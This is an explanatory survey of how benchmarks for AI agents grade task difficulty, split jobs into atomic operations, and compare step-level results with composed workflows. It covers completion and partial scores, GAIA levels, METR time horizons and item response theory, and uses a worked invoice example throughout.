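# Grading AI agent tasks by difficulty and by atomic operations, and what composed tasks show that single-step tests miss

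## Agents, atomic operations and composed tasks

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a desktop. For example, an agent can open a company's portal and file an expense claim, not just explain how to fill one in as a chatbot would. To measure what agents can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for judging the results. Benchmark designers often sort the tasks into difficulty levels, such as easy, medium and hard. Many also break long tasks into small operations and score each one to show which abilities an agent has or lacks.

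This practice raises the questions of how designers grade tasks and break them into parts, and whether results on the parts predict results on the whole. The second question matters in practice because a short test of one operation is easy to build and grade, but users mostly want agents to do the whole job. An agent may fail the job after passing every short test, or finish it despite failing some of them.

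### How researchers run and grade a test

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. It begins with a goal and a first observation, such as a screenshot. The model reasons about the observation and picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the model picks its next action based on everything so far. Some agents act by calling functions in other programs, while computer-use agents move a mouse pointer and type, as a person would. The full record of a run is its trace, or transcript.

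A language model cannot click or open a file unaided. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and carries out the actions it chooses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. A different harness can therefore change the score even if the model stays the same. The score can also change with the budget, which is the limit on the steps or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking the Residual* that budget differences can distort a comparison between separate stages of a job and the whole job, because an agent that starts each stage afresh may get more retries in total than one that does the job in a single run.

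A benchmark task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Because a model's output varies from run to run, researchers often run each task several times. A grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, then judges the result, usually by checking the state of the environment after the agent has finished. That state can differ from what the agent's output describes. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's final message is that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

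### An office job in four operations

For example, an AI agent doing office work might be told to find the paper supplier's October invoice, enter its total before tax in the budget spreadsheet, and email the spreadsheet to the accountant. To do this, the agent has to find the invoice, read its total, enter the figure and send the file.

An atomic operation is the smallest unit of work that a given benchmark scores separately, so these four things are atomic operations if a benchmark scores each of them and nothing smaller. The whole job is a composed task, or workflow, because it needs several atomic operations. The later ones usually depend on the earlier ones; for example, the agent cannot enter a total that it has not read.

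A checkpoint, which some studies call a milestone, is a condition within the task that the grader scores separately, such as "the October cell holds the right amount" or "the accountant has the file". Checkpoints need not match operations one for one. A grader that checks only the spreadsheet cell tests reading and typing together, so a wrong amount does not show which one failed.

Suppose that an agent attempts this job a hundred times, and that a run which fails at one operation achieves nothing afterwards. The counts might look like this:

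| Operation | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Read its total | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Enter it in the spreadsheet | 81 | 76 | 94% |
| Email the file | 76 | 57 | 75% |

The conditional success rate is the success rate at a step among the runs that reached that step. Emailing looks like the weak point here, although the same agent might succeed 95 times in 100 on a separate test where it starts with the finished spreadsheet and only has to send it. That test would miss the 20-point drop in the composed task. The agent may have lost the accountant's address among earlier messages or saved the file somewhere odd, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

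Peng and colleagues note that only runs that succeed at the earlier steps count towards the later conditional rates, so these rates are based on fewer and fewer cases. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, for instance if they are mostly the ones in which the invoice was easy to read.

### Completion rate and partial score

The same hundred runs yield two overall scores. The completion rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts at one task, in which the agent meets every requirement. In the example, it is 57%. The partial score is the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent meets, averaged over tasks. With one checkpoint for each operation, the agent meets 304 of the 400 checkpoints across the hundred runs, or 76%.

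On long tasks, an agent's completion rate can be far below its partial score. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tested computer-use agents on 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, a reimbursement claim, the agent must work out the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank, and react to a message that arrives midway. The older OSWorld benchmark used pass-or-fail grading. *OSWorld 2.0* considers this too coarse for such long work, because an agent that makes no progress gets the same zero as one that does most of the job but misses a last verification. It therefore gives partial credit, using an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent tested, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

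Agents have since improved. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a completion rate of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9%. That run used modified tasks and grading, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Both scores are much higher, but the gap between them is about the same, at 36 points compared with 34 in the earlier run.

The completion rate is the better guide for someone deciding whether to hand work to an agent, because three quarters of the job is of little use to an accountant who never receives the file. The partial score is more informative about agents that complete almost nothing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, uses partial credit to show how far such agents get. Partial credit can also overstate their progress if a task has more easy checkpoints than hard ones.

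A pass-or-fail completion rate can also hide competence. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) analysed 219 failed runs on long chains of requests to simulated web services. In 169 of them, the agent brought the system to the correct final state and failed only because its answer had an error, such as a wrong value or a missing field. Two of the nine simulated settings account for 167 of those cases, so the pattern may be due more to particular tasks than to agents in general.

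### What counts as atomic

Nothing in the invoice job forces a division into four. Benchmark designers have applied the word "atomic" to units of very different sizes.

Papers use "atomic" for units of different sizes. *DocOS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that consult documents while they operate software, lists 16 small atomic actions with the mouse and keyboard, such as clicking and scrolling. In *SkillCraft* (2026), which covers tool use, the atomic unit is a low-level tool that the agent invokes with one call. *AppSelectBench* (2025) defines an atomic task by its purpose, as "the minimal unit of user intent or interaction", such as summing a spreadsheet column. *BrainAgent* (2026), a system for analysing brain signals, calls its easiest tasks "atomic", though they already take a few steps, such as loading data and plotting it.

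*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines atomic tasks most broadly, using whole tasks from the original OSWorld and joining them into chains of two to four. According to figures in *OSWorld 2.0*, one of these tasks takes a person a median of roughly two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. One atomic task in *ChainWorld* can therefore contain dozens of the clicks and keystrokes that *DocOS* treats as atomic.

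The invoice job might count as forty operations if the unit is a click, six if it is a tool call, and one or two if it is a desktop task. A 99% success rate per atomic operation would be excellent for two-minute tasks but much less impressive for clicks, since a single job needs so many of them. Graders also often don't check individual clicks, and under the definition above, an unchecked click is not an atomic operation.

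Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, argue against counting raw actions, because the count depends on which actions the harness offers and how the agent proceeds. They group low-level actions into steps with a goal, so that a series of clicks becomes "adjust title fonts and sizes", and measure a task's complexity by the number of its smallest such steps. Peng and colleagues likewise want each stage to have an acceptance condition, a test of whether it is done, instead of a set number of turns or tool calls, because in programming, for example, one command may change hundreds of files while finding a single fault takes many turns.

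Dividing a job into atomic operations is still a judgement, and two competent designers may do it differently. Measuring tasks by human working time avoids this problem. A model's time horizon uses this measure and is the human working time of tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

### Weaknesses and strengths that step tests hide

A composed test can reveal that an agent loses track of an earlier constraint, which a test of one operation cannot show because it has no earlier steps. In the invented example, the instruction asks for the total before tax. A separate test of invoice reading states that condition in the prompt, next to the document. In the full job, the agent reaches the invoice many steps after the instruction and may enter the total with tax, even though it can read both figures correctly.

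*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents carry out local actions well but drop stated constraints, miss information that arrives midway, guess when they should ask the user, and skip verification.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake, so a low score on them does not by itself prove that the agent has trouble combining steps. Researchers need to compare the score with a prediction. They usually use the product rule, which multiplies the success rates of the separate steps and holds if the steps are independent. The composition gap is how far the observed success rate falls below that prediction.

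A composed test can also reveal a strength, such as the ability to recover from a mistake. An agent may open the September invoice by mistake, notice the wrong date while looking for the total, and go back for the right invoice. A test of the first operation alone would record a failure if it ended when the document opened, while the full task gives the agent a chance to correct the mistake.

Duan and colleagues examined 1,259 traces of agents working on websites and desktop applications and marked 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, though in one case it took 78. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%.

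It is less certain that recovering from errors helps agents complete the task. Among runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Partial recovery was therefore not associated with a higher completion rate than no recovery. These results are also correlations, and easy tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely.

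Another hidden strength is finding solutions that a test's designers did not plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, in a flight-booking test, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen. The grader marked it as a failure. A composed test reveals this ability only if its grader accepts such solutions, which is one reason for *OSWorld 2.0* to check the final state and not the order of the steps.

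Both effects can occur in the same runs, and the overall score shows only their net effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that recovery and dependence between steps can push success well above or below the figure for independent steps. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on chains of twenty, excluding chains considered suspect because no model passed them. That was still 33 points above the product rule's prediction, partly because the grader did not recheck every intermediate step.

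### What each kind of evidence can establish

Probability theory gives the success rate to expect on a composed task if its steps are independent, but experiments are needed to test whether they are. Experiments that chain tasks already tested alone come closest to a direct test, because the component tasks stay the same. The comparison is weaker if the chained version also differs in its instructions, budget or grading. Subtask scores can also be used to forecast success on the full task, but a forecast can be accurate without explaining why agents fail.

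In training studies, researchers teach a model single operations and then test it on combinations. A good result shows that skill at the parts can carry over under that kind of training, but a poor result may reflect the training method. Benchmarks of complete workflows provide the most realistic evidence, measuring how often an agent finishes the work under given conditions. They are also the hardest to interpret, because long workflows tend to contain harder steps as well as more of them.

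Researchers have to intervene to find a cause. Peng and colleagues suggest, for example, rerunning a task after clearing the agent's history or repairing its earlier mistakes, with everything else unchanged. They accept that two reasonable ways of setting the checkpoints could give opposite results for the same tasks, a shortfall under one and a surplus under the other. They would call a finding robust only if its direction is the same under every set of checkpoints the researchers declared in advance.

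## Difficulty levels set from a task's structure

Designers often grade tasks before any agent has tried them, for example so that a new benchmark has both easy and hard ones. They can base the grade on the task's structure, such as how many steps or files it involves or how precisely the user states the goal. Other approaches measure difficulty, either by how long humans take or with item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty from the pattern of models' results.

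A structural grade is a prediction. If the tasks at a higher level really are harder, agents should succeed at fewer of them.

### Counting a person's steps and tools

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, sorted 466 questions for AI assistants into three levels. Each question has a short factual answer, such as the number of patients in a clinical trial, but the assistant usually has to find and combine information to reach it. The person who wrote a question also answered it and recorded the steps and tools used. The levels follow from that record:

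- Level 1 questions generally need no tools, or one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of different tools.
- Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and tools.

These are loose guides. Mialon and colleagues allow a question with fewer than ten steps into Level 3 if it needs complex web navigation. They also put a question about an acne trial in Level 1, although its annotator recorded eight steps. The annotator counted small actions, such as clicking the top search result, and a less detailed record might have listed five or fewer.

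Later papers restate the levels with different step counts. *ReThinker* (2026) gives fewer than five steps for Level 1, five to ten for Level 2 and more than ten for Level 3, while *SCOPE* (2025) gives one or two for Level 1 and three to five for Level 2. By step count alone, the acne question would be in Level 2 under *ReThinker* and above Level 2 under *SCOPE*.

In the original tests, success did fall from level to level:

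| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| People's average time | 6.8 min | 10.5 min | 17.7 min |

Agents have improved a lot since then. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists an agent built on Claude Opus 4 that answered 64.8% of the public validation questions. This overall score doesn't show whether the gap between levels has lasted.

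A step count doesn't measure how hard each step is. One GAIA puzzle lists the pieces of a broken Rubik's cube that someone has found, and the solver must work out the colours of the missing one. This takes careful deduction but no tools, and GPT-4 got it wrong. Mialon and colleagues note that assistants struggle with such puzzles, even though the puzzles are often in Level 1. A step count can also overstate a question's difficulty, because a model may not need the same steps as the annotator. GPT-4 answered some questions without the web browsing that the annotators had needed, mostly because it had memorised some of the facts.

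Wang and colleagues try to put tasks from 43 benchmarks, including GAIA, on a common scale of complexity by counting the steps that have their own goal. They define an agent's autonomy as its performance frontier across tasks of increasing complexity, which is roughly how complex a task can get before the agent stops succeeding. GAIA's levels describe questions rather than agents. Wang and colleagues compare autonomy across types of work, skills, harnesses and models to help people decide how closely to work with an agent on a given job. But a step with its own goal can be trivial or very hard, as the Rubik's cube puzzle shows.

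### Counting links between files

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, count links between files instead of actions. Their 388 office tasks take place in five simulated workspaces, the largest of which has 11,020 files. For each task, annotators draw a graph of the files that an agent must use. Each directed link between two files is an edge, for instance when a spreadsheet supplies the figures for a report. The average task has 5.1 edges, and the edge count puts it in one of three bands:

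| Band | Edges | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–2 | 33.8% |
| Moderate | 3–5 | 36.9% |
| High | 6 or more | 29.4% |

The low and moderate bands each cover three values, which happens to divide the tasks fairly evenly. The cut-offs are not based on evidence that a sixth edge makes a task much harder than a fifth.

Each task also has an Easy, Medium or Hard label, based on the abilities it needs. Easy tasks only require an agent to explore the workspace and use the files that supply the result. Medium tasks mainly require it to understand how the contents of files relate and to use supporting files for context. Hard tasks involve different file types and lineage, so the agent must work out which version of a file came from which.

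On a 100-task subset, agents met an average of 51.4% of the grading criteria on Easy tasks, 46.0% on Medium tasks and 35.7% on Hard tasks. These are partial scores, not completion rates. The paper's introduction gives different averages, 57.6% for Easy and 40.5% for Hard, but the drop is similar (17 points rather than 16). The size of the drop varied by agent. Agents built on GLM-5.1 declined only slightly, while one built on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below 30% on Hard tasks. Human experts, who could use agents as assistants, met 80.7% of the criteria overall and did not do much worse on harder tasks.

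The decline, which Tang and colleagues regard as strong support for their difficulty levels, supports the ability labels but doesn't test the edge bands, and the two often don't match. 14% of tasks are labeled Easy and 34% are in the low edge band, so at least about a fifth of all tasks have few edges but aren't Easy.

The case studies also suggest that the number of files is a poor guide to difficulty. They cover 28 combinations of harness and model on five tasks, all rated Hard. A report on cancer deaths needs four input files, and four combinations met all 21 of its criteria. A logistics plan also needs four files, but 26 of the 28 combinations met fewer than half of its criteria. Agents did better on a market strategy that needs nine files, where 17 combinations met more than half of the criteria. Five tasks are too few to be conclusive, and input files are not the same as edges. Still,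 neither count measures what the agent has to do with the files' contents.

### From an explicit command to a vague goal

*BrainAgent* grades its brain-signal tasks by how much the user leaves for the agent to work out. Level 1 tasks, called "atomic", are short, explicit requests. Level 2 tasks are explicit sequences in which each tool needs the output of an earlier one. For example, the agent might have to identify the stages of sleep, look for a certain pattern of brain activity in one of them, and write a report. At Level 3, the user gives only a vague goal, such as assessing a patient's risk of insomnia caused by anxiety. The agent must choose the analyses itself and often has to combine results about sleep with results about emotion.

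The researchers wrote 20 tasks for each level and ran every task five times on recordings from each of ten people. A run counted as complete if it finished without a software error, even if its analysis was wrong. Averaged over nine models, the completion rate was 81% at Level 1, 79% at Level 2 and 61% at Level 3. Level 3 was the hardest for every model, but six of the nine did slightly better at Level 2 than at Level 1. The other three did worse, including Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from 85% to 60%.

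Successful runs took longer at each higher level for all nine models, but for most models the Level 2 tasks were no harder than the Level 1 tasks. This may be because Level 2 tasks give an explicit sequence of steps, so the agent does not have to work out what to do next. Performance dropped more clearly at Level 3, but the cause is uncertain because these tasks are both vaguer and more likely to combine two fields.

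The order of the levels can also depend on the harness. In *BrainAgent*, a supervisor model plans the work and passes parts of it to other models, which run the tools. When the small model Qwen3-8B did both jobs, it completed 56% of Level 1 runs, 47% of Level 2 runs and 34% of Level 3 runs. With the stronger Qwen-Max as supervisor, completion rates on the same tasks were 74%, 89% and 48%, making Level 2 easier than Level 1.

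### Grading the invoice job by three rules

The earlier invoice job gets different grades under these rules. A person might record eight steps: search the mailbox, open the October invoice, find the total before tax, open the budget spreadsheet, type the figure, save the file, attach it to an email and send it. These steps take an email program, a document viewer and a spreadsheet, so the job fits GAIA's Level 2. Its one file link, from the invoice to the spreadsheet, puts it in *Workspace-Bench*'s low band. It is Level 2 in *BrainAgent* because the instruction is explicit and the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

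Small changes to the job move the grades in different directions:

| Version of the job | GAIA | *Workspace-Bench* edges | *BrainAgent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | Level 2 (8 steps) | Low (1 edge) | Level 2 |
| The supplier has also sent a corrected invoice | Level 2 (about 10 steps) | Low (2 edges) | Level 2 |
| The user only asks the agent to "get October ready for the accountant" | Level 2 | Low | Level 3 |
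| The agent must enter all twelve months | Level 3 (about 40 steps) | High (12 edges) | Level 2 |

Entering twelve invoices raises the grade under both counting rules, although the agent mostly repeats what it did for October. The vague request changes only the *BrainAgent* grade. The corrected invoice changes none of the three grades, but it would move the job from Easy to Hard under *Workspace-Bench*'s ability labels, because the agent has to work out which version is current.

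The test results suggest that the counts don't capture all of the difficulty. Success in *BrainAgent* fell most when the goal became vague, and Tang and colleagues found that tracing file versions was among most agents' weakest abilities. An agent that handles the original job well might therefore have more trouble with one corrected invoice than with eleven extra ordinary ones. This is a guess, since nobody has tested these four versions, and the longer job gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

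### Setting length and difficulty separately

*ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this confusion by generating tasks whose length and difficulty can be set independently. Each task is a grid of 35 cells, such as a weekly course timetable, with some cells left empty. The agent must fill each empty cell by choosing from 25 candidates, only one of which is correct.

Some rules apply to a single slot, such as a maximum course price of 460, and others apply to the whole grid, such as a limit of 10,895 on the total price. The agent can reject most wrong candidates by checking the slot's own rules. A decoy satisfies those rules but breaks a rule for the whole grid, so the agent has to consider the other slots to reject it. In one example, 17 of the 24 wrong candidates for a slot break its own rules and the other seven are decoys.

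The number of hidden slots, from 1 to 21, sets the length of the task, which Yang and colleagues call its horizon. The total number of decoys, from 0 to 25, sets the difficulty. In the invoice job, adding slots would be like adding months to enter, and a decoy would be like an invoice that looks right until the yearly total fails to match the supplier's statement.

Tests on three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model varied the number of slots and the number of decoys separately. With no decoys, the number of steps agents took rose roughly in proportion to the number of slots. With 15 slots, scores fell as the number of decoys rose. Across 13 models and all settings, average scores ranged from 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9% for the largest. The stronger models did worse with more slots or more decoys. The weakest model scored near zero in almost every setting, so its results are little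 help in telling which tasks are harder.

In a grid with 21 slots, each choice limits the later ones because the same rules cover the whole grid. Adding slots therefore adds both choices and connections between them, and either could make a longer grid harder.

Yang and colleagues also show that longer tasks in an existing benchmark are not always harder. In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, telecom tasks took an average of 59.6 steps, retail tasks 26.6 and airline tasks 24.9. Three models succeeded at only about 34–49% of the telecom tasks, as their length would suggest. But all three did best on the retail tasks, at about 74–79%, even though these were slightly longer than the airline tasks.

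### Listing what makes a task hard

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes each task with a profile instead of a single level. The profile can combine any of eight difficulty factors, and a separate list gives the abilities the task needs. The table shows how each factor might appear in the invoice job.

| Difficulty factor | Example in the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal and contextual constraints | The user asks the agent to "get October ready" |
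| Tool and parameter grounding | The agent has two similar email tools and no address for the accountant |
| Structured-information complexity | The invoice is one of thousands of database records |
| Long-context and multi-artifact evidence | The amounts are spread across several long documents |
| Dynamic multi-step planning | The next step depends on whether someone has paid the invoice |
| Multi-source inconsistency | The invoice and the supplier's email give different totals |
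| Progressive disclosure and state evolution | The accountant asks for another format halfway through |
| Risk, reliability and clarification | The agent needs permission to overwrite a final budget |

The Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team uses the same factors in *AgentOmnia* (2026), a system for producing tasks and training agents on them. Each profile is a series of eight yes-or-no values, with one of the factors present marked as the main one. The team chose this over relying on run length, the number of tool calls or model success. A grade based on run length would depend on which agent did the task. On *OmniaBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed similar shares of tasks, 58.5% and 57.1%, but averaged 64 and 39 tool steps per task.

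Separating the factors from the abilities helps explain why an agent fails. For example, handling documents is an ability, and evidence spread across long documents is a factor that makes that ability harder to use. An agent that handles short documents well but fails with long ones has a different problem from an agent that cannot open documents at all. The distinction is not always clear, because "planning and decision making", one of the ten abilities, is hard to tell apart from the factor "dynamic multi-step planning".

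A list of factors is also less useful for ranking tasks. Eight yes-or-no values allow 2⁸ = 256 profiles, which form 32,640 pairs. If adding a factor never makes a task easier, a profile that contains all of another's factors is at least as hard. This ranks 3⁸ − 2⁸ = 6,305 pairs, or about 19%. In the other 81%, each profile has a factor that the other lacks, so the list alone cannot rank them. The list doesn't show, for instance, whether the vague request or the corrected invoice makes the job harder. Yes-or-no values also leave out degree, since a task with two conflicting sources gets the same value as one with twenty.

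Ranking tasks by their number of factors would assume that each factor adds the same difficulty. The published training results don't test that assumption. *AgentOmnia*'s training raised a model's pass rate on the harder part of *OmniaBench* from 9.2% to 37.1%, with gains on tasks with each of the eight factors, which suggests broad improvement. To find out how much difficulty a factor adds, researchers would need to compare versions of the same task with and without it.

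Shen and colleagues themselves used length to select a harder subset of *OmniaBench*. In the largest group of tasks, the agent talks with a simulated user over several turns. From this group, they took the task with the longest planned chain of tool calls in each of 354 domains. They added 290 tasks of other kinds, after removing some of the simpler ones.

Even within this subset, which tasks are harder depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 57.3% of the multi-turn tasks and 60.5% of a group of single-turn tasks, in which the user gives the whole request at the start. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B passed 41.5% of the multi-turn tasks but only 8.0% of the single-turn ones. The single-turn tasks have longer instructions and more data to search, which may hinder a small model much more.

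## Difficulty measured by human working time and by models' results

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the time horizon, the best-known measure based on human working time. Item response theory uses only models' results. Both methods put all tasks on a single scale, which a list of difficulty factors cannot do.

### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled professionals as they attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If two people succeed in 10 and 40 minutes, the geometric mean is √(10 × 40) = 20 minutes, while the ordinary average is 25.

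An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores every run as a pass or a fail. The next step is to fit a curve of success against human time. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve as a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of the logarithm of human time. The formula simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the human time, and h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which predicted success is 50%. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a large group of similar tasks gets less weight, so that a dozen crossword puzzles, for example, don't dominate the result.

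Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so each fourfold increase in human time divides the odds by four. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly. It predicts 94% success on four-minute tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks.

The 80% time horizon is h / 4^(1/β), which is 15 minutes for this agent. With a shallower slope of β = 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be under four minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

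A one-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success on a particular one-hour task can also be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives such an agent the same kind of task every day may therefore see it succeed nearly always or almost never.

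Time horizons at higher success rates are much harder to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Nearly all of them would also have to be free of errors, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

### What the shortest tasks add

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources:

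| Source | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Carry out open-ended machine learning research |

Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks because HCAST had no tasks shorter than about a minute. Each SWAA task has a single step, such as picking a file or completing a line of code, so the agent doesn't have to plan or use tools. Most are decisions that a developer makes many times during a longer job.

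The short SWAA tasks mainly help to measure old models. GPT-2, from 2019, could not do HCAST tasks, so without SWAA its time horizon would be almost unknown. The long-run trend needs a rough starting point, though it matters little whether that horizon was half a second or three seconds. For recent models, METR found that leaving out SWAA changes the horizon by less than 10%.

Better results on short tasks can lower a strong model's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. When METR recalculated its horizons as if it had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

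This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, so predicted success also falls more slowly across long tasks. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours to correct the fit. Careless mistakes on easy tasks can therefore make a model look better at hard ones.

The suite includes both single steps and day-long projects, but it does not test composition directly because the long tasks are not chains of the short ones. If an agent chooses the right file but fails an eight-hour research task, it may have trouble combining steps, or the research may need an ability that none of the short tasks cover. The curve shows only that success falls as human time rises.

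### Longer tasks and the November 2026 update

By January 2026, the best models were passing most of the suite. METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new suite changed some models' horizons considerably:

| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks | 95% confidence interval, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
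| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

Older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, which made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The models had not changed, so the estimated rate of progress depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

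METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

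METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

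Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR compared its earlier estimates with measured times and concluded that about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. If the new estimates are equally accurate, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take a person anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors, but it wouldn't remove a shared tendency to guess too high or too low.

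Models did worse on tasks that need judgment and have no automatic check. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September when testing Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

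Models have still visibly improved on judgment tasks. On evaluation design, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". However, there are too few judgment tasks to estimate a doubling time, and a person has to score each answer.

The same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Faisal also describes a comparison by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly five hours for Google and eleven for OpenAI, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

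Such a gap may arise partly because METR times people who are new to the task, such as freelance contractors. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A horizon based on the maintainers' times would therefore be much shorter for the same model. Real work is also less clearly defined, and they found that models did worse on such "messier" tasks even when the tasks took people the same time.

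### Estimating difficulty from passes and failures

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where an exam board can use it to work out how hard each question is from which students answer it correctly, without deciding the difficulty in advance. In AI benchmarks, models take the place of students and tasks take the place of questions.

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each AI model has one number for its ability and each task has one for its difficulty. The chance of a pass is a logistic function of the difference:

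p = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

Neither the models' abilities nor the tasks' difficulties are known at the start, so the method estimates them together by finding the values that best explain all the results. A task that most models fail gets a high difficulty, but failures by strong models raise it more than failures by weak ones. A model gets more credit for passing hard tasks. The estimates can be used to compare models that attempted different tasks, provided that the tasks overlap enough.

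Suppose the invoice job has two versions that each take a person five minutes, one with a single invoice and one that also includes a corrected invoice. If both weak and strong models pass the first version but only strong models pass the second, item response theory rates the second as harder. METR's method rates them as equally difficult because it uses human working time instead of a difficulty estimated from models' results.

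The ability and difficulty scores have no natural unit. Adding ten to all of them would leave the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 3 means nothing by itself. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a similar method to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The index can include tasks that nobody has timed, but its scores are harder to interpret than a horizon in hours.

Using one number per task also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, but in *OmniaBench* the order depended on the model. Because the method needs results, it can't grade a task that no model has tried.

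### A range where longer tasks are not harder

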